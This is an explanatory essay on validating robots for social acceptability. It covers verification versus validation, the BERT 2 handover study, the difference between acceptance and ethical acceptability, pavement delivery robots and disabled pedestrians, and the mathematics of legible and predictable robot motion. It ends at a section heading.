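# Social acceptability as a validation target for robots and AI assistants

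## What validation asks of a robot that works among people

A robot is socially acceptable when its behaviour is fit to be accepted by the people it affects, whether or not they asked for the robot. The idea belongs to human–robot interaction, the study of what people do and feel around robots, but much of its vocabulary comes from systems engineering. Engineers in that field have long distinguished between whether a machine meets its specification and whether it suits the people it is meant for. The two fields have become more closely connected since robots began to move from fenced factory cells into hospital corridors, airports, pavements and homes, where most of the people around them are busy with something else.

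Suppose a hospital delivery robot has to carry a tray of medicines from the pharmacy to a ward within ten minutes without hitting anybody. It arrives in eight minutes and touches no one, but on the way it drives down the middle of a corridor. A nurse coming towards it flattens herself against the wall until it has passed. A visitor on crutches, who can't get out of the way that fast, turns round and goes back.

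The robot met every requirement in its task specification, the written statement of what it has to do, which covers the destination, the deadline and the ban on collisions. This is task correctness, which means that the system reaches its goal on time and no forbidden event happens along the way. The specification does not cover what the nurse or the visitor had to do, so their actions cannot make the delivery incorrect. An engineer could add a rule that the robot must never pass anyone at less than half a metre. The same run might still comply, because the nurse made the half-metre herself by pressing against the wall and the visitor never came near enough for the rule to apply.

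In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, a nurse at Tacoma General, a hospital in Washington state, describes how a delivery robot called Moxi followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride up to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave and ride back down. Moxi's problems weren't purely social, though, because nurses in the same hospital group also complained that it got lost, which is an ordinary failure at the task.

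In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of two robot cleaning systems working among airport passengers. The robots mopped the floors and mostly avoided collisions, and the airport staff involved considered them a success. But they also stopped suddenly for no reason passers-by could see, which left people unsure who should go first, and they blocked toilet doors while cleaning along the walls. Brown and colleagues selected revealing incidents from a small amount of video, so their study does not show how often such problems occur, and they acknowledge that each delay was brief.

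Pedestrians also do much of the avoiding. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts and found that people consistently gave way while the robots rarely moved aside. A robot would sound a car horn or play a polite request to let it through. If a robot has no collisions under these conditions, that is partly because pedestrians move out of its way.

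### Building the system right, building the right system

In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that the system and its specification meet the needs of the people it serves or affects. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon (2020) puts this distinction to roboticists as two questions: "Are we building the system right?" and "Are we building the right system?"

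NASA's handbook for systems engineers has separate chapters on verification and validation, titled *Product Verification* and *Product Validation*. In verification, engineers or technicians test a product against its requirements in controlled conditions. In validation, the people who will operate the product try it, where possible in its intended setting, and engineers compare the result with what customers and other interested parties expected. The validation chapter includes a box on systems that pass verification but fail validation. To address this, NASA mostly recommends talking with those parties early and often, and redesigning the system when those talks come too late. Engineers therefore already plan for the kind of failure in which a robot meets its specification but still fails people.

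Official definitions of validation differ on whose needs count. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, lists several. An IEEE software standard covers only the needs of users, while the Project Management Institute includes the customer and "other identified stakeholders". Because of the word "identified", a visitor on crutches counts as a stakeholder only if somebody thought of him beforehand.

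A user sets the robot its task or operates it, like the pharmacist who loaded the tray. A co-worker shares a workplace with the robot and has to fit her own job around it. The nurse is a co-worker, and also a user if she ordered the medicines. The visitor is a bystander, someone who neither uses the robot nor chose to be near it. "People nearby" means everyone the robot can affect while it works. Scholtz's 2002 paper *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* distinguishes similar roles, namely supervisors, operators, mechanics, teammates and bystanders. On its account, a bystander does not deal with the robot directly but still needs some idea of how it will behave, because the two share a space. Operators can expect a screen for this, but bystanders have to judge from the robot itself.

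Even co-workers can disagree about whether a robot is acceptable. According to the summary in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), Mutlu and Forlizzi found that one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented the same robot, depending on workload and on the interruptions it caused. The space available to a robot can also change during the day. Participants in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a design study of healthcare robots, pointed out that emergency department aisles narrow when trolleys line the walls, and that nurses sometimes walk sideways to get through. At the busiest hour, a robot may be unable to keep the passing distance that suits a quiet afternoon.

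### The Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project

In 2013 a British project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, set out to combine engineering methods with the study of people. It had £1.2 million of public research money for three and a half years, according to the University of Bristol's *New £1.2 million research project to make robots more trustworthy* (2013). Verification specialists from Liverpool and Bristol worked with a human–robot interaction group at Hertfordshire, which ran experiments with domestic robots. Michael Fisher, who led the Liverpool team, said at the launch that trustworthiness had many facets, including safety analysis, physical reliability and "human perceptions of such safe operation". According to the project's website, RoboSafe, the motive was that robot assistants had stayed in laboratories or in jobs that kept them physically apart from people because there was no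 credible safety framework.

The plan, as Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, laid it out, starts from what users need. Engineers turn those needs into a specification, design the robot from the specification, and build it. They then check the work in three ways:

- Formal verification, which uses mathematics to examine every possible behaviour of a model, compares the design with the specification.
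- Simulation-based testing compares the design with the finished robot, and the finished robot with the specification.
- In the end-user evaluation, people try the robot, and the researchers compare the outcome with the needs they began from.

Only the evaluation with people checks the robot against the needs it was meant to meet. Formal verification and simulation each compare one product of the engineers' work with another, so both can pass even if the engineers lost something when they turned those needs into a specification.

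### Handing over a table leg

The project's worked example is a robot handing a table leg to a person, studied in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016). The robot, BERT 2, is an upper-body humanoid that helps the person assemble a table. When the person signals, the robot picks up a leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot then computes three yes-or-no conditions: whether the person is looking at the leg, whether a hand is on it, and whether someone is pulling. It lets go only if all three hold in time.

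The team wrote eight requirements, several of which took international safety standards for robots into account. The main one required a success rate of 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory. Others required the robot to release the leg if the person was ready and keep it if not, to decide within a time limit, and to move its hand slowly near the person.

For formal verification, the team wrote about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a program that explores every path through a model and computes how probable an outcome is. The model represents the person as a short list of states. The team set the probability that she loses interest to zero and assumed that she always looks, reaches and pulls correctly. For simulation, they ran the robot's real control code in a virtual world with simple physics and a simulated head and hand in place of the person. Small programs called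 assertion monitors checked each requirement during the run. For the experiments, ten volunteers each took the leg from the real robot ten times.

The more realistic methods here cover fewer of the possible situations. PRISM covers everything in its model, but the model leaves out nearly all of the physical world. A simulator includes weight, friction and moving joints, but it only samples what could happen, and each simulated handover took about 69 seconds. Laboratory trials use real hands and a real gripper, but running even a hundred of them is a lot of work.

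At first the three methods disagreed badly.

| Method | Who takes the leg | What the team examined | First success rate | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A few states in a program | Every path through the model | 99.999% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | A simulated head and hand | 100 runs, later 500 | 80% | 87.8% |
| Experiment | Ten trained volunteers | 100 handovers | 88% | no revision |

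When methods disagree, Webster and colleagues look for the fault in three places: the model of the system, the formal version of the requirement, or the software tool. In this case the models were wrong. The simulated robot dropped the leg in a fifth of its runs. The team had the real robot grasp and carry it a hundred times, counted three drops, and gave the simulator better values for its physics. The formal model had no drops at all. It also let the sensors try again and again until the robot timed out, so an occasional false reading hardly mattered, whereas in the laboratory a false reading could sink the whole handover. The team rewrote the model so that each sensor reads once, and put in the failure rates from the experiment: 7 in 98 for pressure, 3 in 98 for hand location, 2% for the grip. They added 0.2% for a software crash. The success rate is then a simple product:

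(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

BERT 2 therefore passes the 60% requirement and fails the 95% one.

The final agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the other two methods used failure rates from the experiment and so were very unlikely to land far from 88%. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match makes the simulator look somewhat better than it is. A better reason to combine methods is that each revealed things the others missed. The crash occurred once in 500 simulated runs and never in the laboratory. Real hands regularly came within ten centimetres of the robot, but the simulated hand never did. Simulation and experiment both showed the robot exceeding its own speed limit as it reset, in 63 of 500 runs and 20 of 98 respectively. (The paper's text gives 78 failures for the experiment, but its results table lists 78 as the passes.) If the methods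 still disagree after every repair, Webster and colleagues suggest using the weakest claim that all of them support. For example, estimates of 92%, 93% and 98% would justify "at least 92%".

### What no monitor can check

Engineers also face a trade-off between precision and expressiveness when they write requirements. A logical formula is exact, but it can refer only to what the model contains. BERT 2's formal model had no distances or speeds, so three of the eight requirements had no formula. Program code can express more than a formula can, and plain English can express more still. Webster and colleagues note briefly that "subjective requirements such as user satisfaction are difficult to model in programming languages". The case of the nurse against the wall involves a subjective requirement of this kind.

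An assertion monitor checks variables, such as whether the gripper opened or how fast the arm moved. It cannot check whether a person is satisfied with the robot, because the simulated person is only a head and a hand that pulls with a certain force. A programmer could add a variable called "satisfied" and make it true whenever the robot stays slow and half a metre away, but this rule would only encode the programmer's assumption about what satisfies people. Testing that assumption still requires comparing it with what people report, or how they behave, around the actual robot.

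In the handover study, one requirement was that the robot hand over a table leg if the person was ready. The robot met this requirement in all 446 simulated tests that triggered it, but in only 88 of 98 tests with real people. In simulation, "ready" meant that the robot's three sensors agreed, while in the laboratory the researchers judged readiness by watching the person. So ten times a person pulled on a table leg that the robot did not release, and the simulator's check could not detect this. Readiness is at least visible from outside, and an engineer who notices the mistake can fix the monitor, but it is harder to see whether the person minded.

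Experiments with people can fill the gap if the researchers ask participants about their experience. Dixon lists physical testing under both verification and validation, and the same session can serve for either, depending on whether the researchers count handovers or find out what the person thought of them. The BERT 2 team mostly counted handovers, and none of the eight requirements concerns how the handover felt. Eight of the ten volunteers had a background in robotics, none was a passer-by, and all ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. After this practice they were always ready, so the laboratory experiment never tested the rule against handing the leg to an unready person. Webster and colleagues chose this group to demonstrate a method and acknowledge that a larger and more varied one would allow a fuller validation.

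They also suggest extending the scheme to robots in everyday service, where the end users' actual requirements would replace any written model of them. For the hospital robot, that would include the pharmacist and probably the nurse. The visitor on crutches is not an end user and has already left, so a team that wants his judgement will have to find him.

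## Acceptance, acceptability and the people whose judgement counts

A team that seeks out the visitor on crutches could count how often he uses that corridor again. This would measure acceptance, the observed fact that people use, tolerate or approve of a system. The team could also ask him whether a robot ought to drive like that past people who can't step aside. His answer would be evidence about acceptability, the judgement that the robot's behaviour is fit to be accepted.

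Researchers can observe acceptance, because it is something people do. Acceptability is a judgement that needs reasons. People can accept a robot that is not acceptable, or reject one that is. Suppose the corridor is the only way to the ward where the visitor's wife is a patient. He edges past the robot every afternoon, so the count shows steady acceptance, even though nobody should have allowed the robot to drive that way. The pedestrians in Seoul who kept giving way to delivery robots may also have been accepting behaviour that was not acceptable.

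People can reject a system that is fit to be accepted. Suppose the residents of a care home refuse a robot that brings them water at night because of a rumour that it films them. The robot has no camera, is slow and quiet, and would spare some of them a fall. Their refusal is still informative, because it suggests that whoever installed the robot never explained it properly. *Telemedicine in nursing homes*, a paper on remote medical consultations, describes how people may accept something ethically unjustifiable, as well as refuse something justifiable, as these residents do.

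Ruo, Arreghini and colleagues (2024) use the words differently in *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots*. They define acceptability as a user's favourable evaluation on first meeting a robot, and acceptance as a favourable verdict after long use. Both are judgements made by the individual user. Their example is a receptionist robot that has to detect visitors who walk up and stop in front of it, and ignore those who are passing. That is sensible for starting a conversation, but the people walking past still have to share the lobby with the robot.

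### What acceptance models predict

The best-known models of acceptance were first developed for workplace software. Fred Davis published the technology acceptance model in 1989 to explain why people take up some software and ignore the rest. In this model, perceived usefulness is the belief that a system would improve one's performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. Both beliefs raise a person's intention to use the system, which in turn predicts use. Ease of use also has an indirect effect, because people tend to find an easier system more useful. Researchers measure each belief by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements, then estimate how much each belief contributes.

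Other models followed, and *Parental Acceptance of Children's Storytelling Robots* describes how Venkatesh and colleagues compared eight of them and merged them into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). UTAUT keeps usefulness and ease of use but calls them performance expectancy and effort expectancy. It adds social influence (whether the people who matter to you think you should use the system) and facilitating conditions (such as equipment and technical help). The weight of each factor can vary with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary.

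Neither model suits a robot that is meant to keep people company, so Marcel Heerink and colleagues built the Almere model in 2010 for older adults and social robots. It adds enjoyment, trust, anxiety and the robot's perceived ability to adapt to its user. It also includes how sociable the robot seems and how far people feel they are with somebody when they talk to it. A care home could learn a good deal from a questionnaire on these factors about whether residents will keep using a talking robot.

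All three models predict use, so they are a poor guide to the views of people who will never use the robot. A typical item is "I intend to use this robot in the next few months". The visitor on crutches would say no whether he liked the robot or loathed it, because he has no medicines to send. The questions about beliefs don't work for him either, because he doesn't operate the robot and so can't find it easy or hard to use. A yes can also mislead, since someone who orders dinner by robot every Friday may resent meeting one on the way to the station.

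The models also measure whether people use a technology, which is the wrong outcome for bystanders. A bystander who dislikes a robot may step into the road, take another route, complain or stay at home, and none of these is a form of non-use. Even studies of robots that work in the street can focus on users. Tanriverdi and Alppay apply Davis's model to the appearance of delivery robots in open public spaces, but they set out to explain the experience that users anticipate.

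Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, argue that such models fall short for unplanned and unsolicited encounters with delivery robots on the street. They add existence acceptance, which is whether people accept the robot being there at all, regardless of whether they want to use it. This is closer to what a bystander can have an opinion about. But it is still a form of acceptance, and a person can accept a robot's existence because she sees no way to get rid of it.

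### People who never asked for the robot

Researchers in human–computer interaction encountered a version of this problem with phones. In 2010 Julie Rico and Stephen Brewster asked people where, and in front of whom, they would be willing to control a phone with gestures, and found that willingness depended heavily on both. The thought of spectators held people back, but spectators also have their own views, which may differ from the user's. Someone wearing camera glasses may feel at ease while the person opposite objects to being filmed. Marion Koelle and colleagues, who surveyed this research in 2020, treat the user's view and the spectator's as separate things to study.

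Delivery robots make the split wider. A person who waves a phone about on a bus can see other passengers staring, and can stop. A delivery robot's customer is at home and doesn't see passers-by glare at it, so nobody feels embarrassed and the social pressure that normally restrains people in public has no effect.

Human–robot interaction researchers have had their own term for these passers-by since about 2020, when the workshop *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020) called them incidentally copresent persons, or InCoPs, meaning people who do not seek out a robot but happen to be where it is. "Bystander" covers nearly the same people. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of how people respond to an uncertain robot in the street, treats the two terms as equivalent and points out that bystanders can become helpers when a robot is in difficulty.

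Researchers mostly study such people by watching them outdoors. *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022) draws on more than three hundred encounters in a public space. The researchers used breaching experiments, in which somebody deliberately breaks an unspoken rule to reveal how others make sense of it. They also looked at how people categorised the robot, since someone who takes it for a vehicle will treat it differently from someone who takes it for a toy. In *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025) observed pedestrians who happened to be near the machines and had no task involving them.

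Observation records behaviour that questionnaires about use would miss. It can't show whether someone who stepped aside for a robot did so gladly, and it leaves out people who saw the robot early and took another route.

### When acceptance is good evidence

Philosophers of technology distinguished acceptance from acceptability well before delivery robots were common, mostly in discussing power stations, wind farms and waste dumps. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the technology that takes into account the moral issues its introduction raises. Taebi quotes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel on "the danger of equating acceptance with acceptability". A survey cannot by itself establish that people ought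 to tolerate a technology.

One of Taebi's cases comes from Louisiana, where a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and some did. The facility was a uranium enrichment plant, and the company never explained the radiological risks or gave an estimate of their size. It also consulted communities farther away and passed over those closest to the sites. The acceptance came from people who didn't know what they were accepting and would not have lived beside it.

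Taebi lists other ways acceptance can mislead. The benefits may go to one group and the burdens to another, including people not yet born. A company may buy a poor community's agreement with compensation that comes close to a bribe. An unfair procedure may shut out people with little power. Some risks also cross borders. Taebi's example is nuclear waste, which rich countries would regularly send to poorer ones if only the host country's willingness mattered.

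A delivery robot matters much less than a waste repository, but the list still helps us judge when acceptance is useful evidence. Acceptance is stronger evidence when the people who accept the robot know what it does, bear the burden themselves and could easily refuse. The visitor on crutches meets the first two conditions, but he can refuse only by not seeing his wife.

Letting experts settle acceptability among themselves would also be a mistake. Taebi complains that ethical analyses of risk are mostly conceptual and leave out the opinions of the people affected. People have a right to be informed about risks that others impose on them and to consent to them. A democracy ought to make room for differing values, and local people know things that outsiders don't. But consent cannot mean that everyone has a veto. Taebi cites Hansson's point that such a veto is unrealistic for large engineering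 projects, and on a pavement it would let a single objector forbid robots, café tables and cycle racks.

Taebi proposes joining the two kinds of inquiry through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from John Rawls that Norman Daniels developed. One moves back and forth between considered judgements about particular situations, principles that seem to govern those judgements, and broader moral theory, revising whichever fits worst until all three cohere. Somebody might begin with the judgement that a robot must not leave a wheelchair user stranded at the kerb. The principle that whoever can move most easily should give way would explain this judgement. But that principle has awkward results when the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre and the person in its way is a healthy teenager, so it needs an exception for urgent loads, which one would then have to reconcile with a wider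 view of fairness.

The method's obvious weakness is that its result depends on whose judgements it includes. If no wheelchair user takes part, the other participants may reach a coherent equilibrium that leaves wheelchair users stranded. The method organises the argument about acceptability, but someone still has to recruit the right people.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots are the largest test of these ideas so far. These small wheeled boxes carry takeaways and groceries, at up to four miles an hour in Britain. According to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*, they work in more than 80 cities, and the biggest operator, Starship Technologies, has made over ten million deliveries. Living Streets is a British walking charity that wants the robots off the pavement, and it chose its incidents to support that campaign. Even so, the ten million deliveries show that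 many customers accept the robots.

The most serious complaints concern disabled people. In an open letter of June 2026, printed in its *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), the charity Living Streets argues that a white cane or a guide dog cannot reliably detect the robots. Operators program the robots to stay on the pavement, so where there isn't room for a robot and a wheelchair side by side, neither can get past. A pedestrian who walks easily can step into the road, but a wheelchair user may have no dropped kerb nearby, and guide dogs are trained not to lead their owners off the pavement. In Pittsburgh, a robot blocked a student from reaching the only dropped kerb. A robot's safety rules usually require it to stop when a person is close, but in these cases the stationary robot is the obstacle.

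British pavements were already difficult for disabled people before robots arrived. *Street hazards endangering blind pedestrians, charity warns* (Eichler, 2025) reports a Royal National Institute of Blind People poll of 1,200 people, in which about 61% could not make all the walking journeys they needed to. Asked about barriers, 82% named vehicles parked on pavements and 56% named temporary obstructions such as bin bags. A robot adds a moving obstacle, which may be enough to make a route unusable for somebody who only just manages it, even though an operator could fairly argue that parked cars do far more harm.

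Many residents like the delivery robots or don't mind them. *Arlington's new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals* (Egitto, 2026) reports that when Avride began deliveries in Arlington, Virginia, in June 2026, its robots mostly drew curious glances and people taking photographs. Some locals went online to praise the convenience of similar services elsewhere, such as the one at George Mason University.

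Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, California, where the official in charge described complaints as "pretty infrequent" (Next City, *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, 2026). Complaints probably undercount the problems, because a blind person who walks into a robot may not know whose it is or whom to tell. Still, if the robots were causing serious problems for many people, the city would probably have received more complaints. Coco also sends the locations of badly parked scooters and other obstructions to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, so its robots may help some disabled pedestrians even though they get in the way of others.

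Polls in Britain are less favourable to the robots, though the best-known figure is uncertain. Living Streets' campaign page *My pavements are not for sale* reports that half of Britons think the robots should not be allowed on the pavement and four in five expect them to cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians, but it doesn't name the pollster. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the charity cited a recent YouGov poll with the same four in five but with 60% against the robots, and gave neither the sample size nor the dates. The matching four in five suggests that both sets of figures come from a single survey, but if so, half and 60% can't both be exact. Until somebody publishes the question and the sample, the safest conclusion is that opposition is widespread.

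If the 60% figure is right, at least a fifth of the people in that poll expected trouble for blind or disabled pedestrians and still did not say the robots should be removed. They may have thought the trouble would be small or the benefit worth it, but most of them presumably would not face that trouble themselves. This is Taebi's problem of benefits and burdens falling on different people, which a headline percentage does not show.

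Answers may also depend on whether pollsters address people as customers or as pedestrians. In early 2025, 37% of British online shoppers felt negative about robots delivering packages, according to YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered* (2025), well below either of Living Streets' figures. Such a gap would fit Abrams and colleagues' distinction between using a robot and living with its existence, but the surveys also differ in date and population, so they don't prove that this distinction explains the gap.

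In an American poll, by contrast, many people approved of delivery robots without preferring to use one. Alice 96.5's *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025) reports that 40% thought the robots were a good thing and 35% opposed them, but only 5% would rather have a robot than a person bring their food. So at least seven in eight of those who approved did not prefer a robot for themselves. A model built to predict intention to use could easily have classed many of them as unconvinced.

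### Who gets to decide

Some cities have banned the robots because of these objections. Toronto did so in 2021 over concerns about access for disabled people, and Living Streets reports a ban across a large part of Chicago after residents campaigned about clogged pavements and injuries. San Francisco and Vancouver allow the robots within limits or as pilot schemes. Pennsylvania classifies them as pedestrians, with the same right to use the pavement as a person on foot.

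*Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology* summarises a scheme by Wüstenhagen and colleagues that distinguishes market acceptance by buyers, community acceptance by people who live with the technology, and socio-political acceptance by the wider public and policymakers. These groups can disagree even when they overlap. For example, a delivery company can have many customers in a district where residents are petitioning against it, and some of those customers may have signed the petitions.

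Pavement delivery robots arrived in Britain before anyone had settled who should decide whether to allow them. They have operated in Milton Keynes since 2018. In May 2026 the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the government had no involvement in any pavement robot operation and had approved none (Lightwood 2026, *Delivery Services*). In July the minister said that existing schemes ran in partnership with the local authority. Living Streets disputes this for at least one place. It reports that Starship set up a robot hub at a scout hut in Sheffield without telling residents, councillors or council officers, and that the council's electoral manager found it while checking the building as a polling station. The council opened a planning investigation.

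That same month an MP asked the Department for Transport (2026) what assessment it had made of the robots' effect on disabled people, including guide dog owners and wheelchair users. Lightwood replied, as quoted in Business Matters, that understanding the effect on pedestrians would be "a key part" of new trials. The minister also promised a detailed public consultation before any permanent rules. Local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial. This would be fairer than the procedure in Sheffield, but it comes eight years after the first deployments. Living Streets fears that a consultation held with robots already on the streets will tend to approve what is there.

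Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, which is about to start robot deliveries in five British areas, expects the objections to fade. Kuusi says concerns are easy to raise "on paper", but once people see the robots at work "they blend in". Kuusi may well be right that people will accept the robots, but people can get used to stepping into the gutter to let a robot pass, so their acceptance wouldn't show that the robots are acceptable. Taebi warns against this shift from asking why people reject a technology to asking how to make sure they accept it.

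Some objections have nothing to do with how a robot behaves. In October 2026 police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, and charged her with disorderly conduct after she stood in front of an Avride delivery robot and refused an order to move. Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that her complaint was that the robots take work from human couriers and enrich large companies, and that she intends to keep blocking them. Scheer and Sonnberger argue that people who reject a technology are fundamentally rejecting the actors responsible for it. Their argument fits Marvin closely but fits the student in Pittsburgh less well, because the student needed the kerb no matter who owned the robot.

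An engineer could deal with the student's complaint by making the robot wait somewhere else. No change to how a robot moves would satisfy Marvin, who might agree that the one she stopped had been driving well.

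## Predictability and legibility: two definitions and their mathematics

Many other complaints concern the way a robot moves. The airport passengers who hesitated in front of a cleaning robot could not tell where it was about to go. To fix this, an engineer would first need a definition of "easy to read" that a computer can evaluate while it plans the robot's path. The usual starting point is still a pair of definitions from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*.

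Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictability from legibility, where roboticists had tended to assume that a robot which moves as people expect also makes its intentions clear. Predictability is how well a motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the motion. People routinely reason in both directions, from goal to motion and from motion to goal. If you know that a colleague wants coffee, you expect her to pour beans into the grinder, and if you see her pouring beans, you infer that she wants coffee.

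Handwriting can be predictable without being legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, point out that people write diaries in their everyday handwriting but write more carefully for other readers. A friend who opened the diary would find the scrawl they expected but might be unable to read it.

When a robot arm has only one plausible goal, a predictable motion is also legible. If a single bottle stands on the table, people expect a straight reach, and that reach shows at once what the arm will grasp. If a second bottle stands next to the first, a straight reach fits both bottles for most of the way. The arm can make its target clear by swinging wide, away from the wrong bottle, but people don't expect that motion.

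### From a cost to a probability

The mathematical model starts with a cost function, C, which gives every possible path a number, with lower numbers for paths the observer considers more efficient. C might measure only the length of the path, or it might also count jerky movements and close passes to obstacles. The model relies on the principle of rational action from psychology, which holds that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Psychologists have found that people expect this of robots too.

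On this assumption, the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one, and predictability falls as cost rises:

predictability = exp(−C(path))

An observer would hardly be astonished by a path that wobbles a little, so the model does not rule out inefficient paths. It makes them exponentially less likely:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

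Now suppose the observer has watched the robot travel from its start, S, to its present position, Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for a particular goal, G:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to goal G before the robot moved. A nurse who knows that the robot always visits the pharmacy at noon needs very little evidence from its motion to infer its goal at that time. P(S→Q | G) is the probability of the observed movement from S to Q if the robot is heading for G. It equals the share of all paths from S to G, weighted by their probability, that begin with that movement.

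There are infinitely many such paths. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method, which treats the cost as a quadratic function and replaces each sum over paths with a constant times the contribution of the cheapest path. If V(Q, G) stands for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the result is:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)]) × P(G)

The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour, which is the cost of reaching G by way of the observed movement minus the cost of going there directly. A goal is probable if the movement so far would be a small detour on the way to it. Dividing by the total for all the goals makes the probabilities add up to one.

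### A worked example

A robot starts at (0, 0). There are two possible goals, one on the left at (−1, 4) and one on the right at (1, 4), and the observer initially considers them equally likely. Cost is path length, and each goal is 4.12 units from the start. The robot is heading for the goal on the right.

A quarter of the way along the straight path, the robot is at (0.25, 1). It has travelled 1.03 units and has 3.09 left if its goal is the right one, or 3.25 if it is the left one. The detour is therefore 0 for the right goal and 0.16 for the left. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.16) ≈ 0.85, the probability of the right goal is 1 ÷ 1.85, or 0.54, so the observer still has little idea which goal the robot is heading for.

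Suppose instead that the robot bends its path through (0.75, 1). At that point it has travelled 1.25 units and is 3.01 units from the right goal and 3.47 from the left. The detours are 0.14 and 0.60, and the probability of the right goal rises to 0.61. The whole path is 3.3% longer than the straight one, and its predictability score is 13% lower.

The bend's effect, a rise from 0.54 to 0.61, is small, but its size depends on how strongly the observer expects efficiency. Multiplying all the costs by 5 represents an observer who finds detours much more surprising, and the same two paths then give 0.69 and 0.91. As the multiplier approaches infinity, the observer expects perfect efficiency, and at zero she considers every path equally likely.

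Legibility also requires the observer to reach the right answer early. The legibility score is an average of the probability of the true goal over the whole path, with more weight on the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

Here T is the total time, so the weight falls steadily to zero as the robot arrives. We can approximate this by checking the robot at the start and at heights 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities on the straight path are 0.50, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.73, with a weighted average of 0.56. On the bent path they are 0.50, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.76, with a weighted average of 0.59.

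To generate legible motion, a planner starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises this score fastest. The resulting paths exaggerate the robot's movement away from the wrong goal. Animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose, but here it follows from the mathematics without being explicitly programmed.

Exaggerating a motion doesn't always make it more legible. If the true goal lies between two others, any bend points towards one of the wrong ones, so the straight path is also the most legible. Dragan and Srinivasa give an example in which legible motion passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this makes it easier to tell which of two goals the robot is heading for. If the obstacle were a person, the more legible path would bring the robot closer to them.

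### Limiting the exaggeration

The model has a serious flaw in that its probabilities depend only on the robot's present position, however inefficient the route there. The cost of the movement so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal the observer considers, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Nothing in the score therefore stops the robot from swinging wider and wider. For a case with two goals and a cost that depends on squared speed, Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a planner can always raise the score by bending the path further.

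Their remedy is an upper limit on the cost of the path, C(path) ≤ β. They call the paths within this limit a trust region, because outside it they no longer trust the model to describe how people reason. When a path reaches the limit, the planner in effect maximises

legibility − λ × C(path)

where λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. This keeps the exaggeration in check, but it leaves the model of the observer as it was, and someone still has to choose β.

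In the 2013 model, the observer is certain that the robot is heading for one of the listed goals, but real people may also suspect that it has broken down or is doing something they haven't thought of. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds this possibility to the observer model as an extra hypothesis, under which every path is equally likely. The hypothesis starts with a low probability, which rises when the robot's behaviour fits none of the known goals.

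To see how much difference this makes, suppose "something else" has a fixed weight of 0.1, on a scale where a perfectly efficient path to a goal has a weight of 1. This weight is arbitrary, but any small number gives the same pattern.

| Path bends through | Extra length | Right goal, if only two goals are possible | Right goal, if "something else" is possible | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
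| (0.25, 1), the straight path | none | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| (0.75, 1) | 3.3% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| (3, 1) | 64% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| (10, 1) | 374% | 0.87 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 |

In the two-goal model, a robot that detours to (10, 1), making its trip nearly five times as long, is the most legible of the four. An observer who can consider explanations other than the two goals would conclude that the robot was heading to neither. A large bend therefore makes the robot less legible to her, although a slight one helps.

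### What people expected and what they understood

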